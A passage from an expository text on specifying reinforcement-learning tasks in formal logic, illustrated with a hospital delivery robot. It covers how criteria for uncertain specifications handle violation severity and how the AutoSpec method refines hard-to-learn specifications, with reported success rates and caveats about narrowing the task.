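None of the criteria accounts for how bad a violation would be. In one of Shah and colleagues' examples, translated to the hospital, the robot must reach the ward without a collision, and with probability 0.3 it must also visit the pharmacy first. Under minimum regret, going straight to the ward scores 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Going through the pharmacy scores 1 without a collision and −1 with one, since a collision violates both formulas. Even if the direct route is safe, the pharmacy route scores higher on average as long as its risk of collision is below 30%. The chance-constrained criterion can also drop an improbable formula, even if it forbids something disastrous.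 A hospital would have to add weights for severity.

The method translates the whole distribution into a reward machine, so standard learning algorithms can use it. The method covers formulas that combine a safety requirement with one that a finite run can confirm. The spill clause would need a deadline to qualify.

### Refining a formula that is hard to learn

A formula can also be right but too coarse to learn from. Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025), in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, present AutoSpec, which rewrites such specifications without asking the user. It works with SpectRL, a language for finite tasks such as "reach the ward while avoiding the stairs, then reach the kitchen". Each task becomes a graph whose edges are single legs of the journey. When the agent's success rate on a leg is too low, AutoSpec examines recorded runs and tries several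 changes, keeping the first that works well enough. In small grid worlds designed to show one problem each, the success rates were:

| Problem | Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the target region is a trap | Keep only the part around states that successful runs reached | 15% | 85% |
| The shortest path is dangerous | Forbid the area where runs failed | 30% | 75% |
| The leg is too long | Add a waypoint near the middle of successful runs | 20% | 90% |
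| Some starting points are hopeless | Keep only the side of a dividing plane where runs succeeded | 40% | 80% |

If none of these changes works, AutoSpec searches for a detour through another region in the graph. In randomly generated worlds with 100 rooms, it raised the success rate from about 20% to 60%, while the running time grew from 240 to 390 seconds on average. But it needs some successful runs to learn from. With a learning algorithm that spread its exploration over all the legs at once, some legs had no successful runs, so AutoSpec could not refine them.

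Ambadkar and colleagues prove that every run that satisfies the refined specification also satisfies the original, so a policy is never more likely to satisfy the refined specification than the original. Refinement helps because the narrower task gives the learner more guidance, which leads it to a better policy.

Behaviour that satisfies the original formula may not satisfy the refined one, so refinement can narrow the task. Suppose the task is to deliver a meal to any bed on the ward, and the robot's early successes are all at the beds near the door. AutoSpec may shrink the target to those beds. Every delivery still satisfies the original formula, but the robot now has no reason to learn the way to the other beds. If the hospital wanted all patients to get meals, its formula was already wrong, and the refinement makes certain a failure that was previously only possible. Removing starting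 points needs similar care, because the robot can aim for a better place to begin the second leg of a journey but cannot choose where the first leg begins.

A designer can catch such changes by reading the refined specification before accepting it. For example, a target region that no longer covers half the ward's beds is easy to spot on a floor plan.
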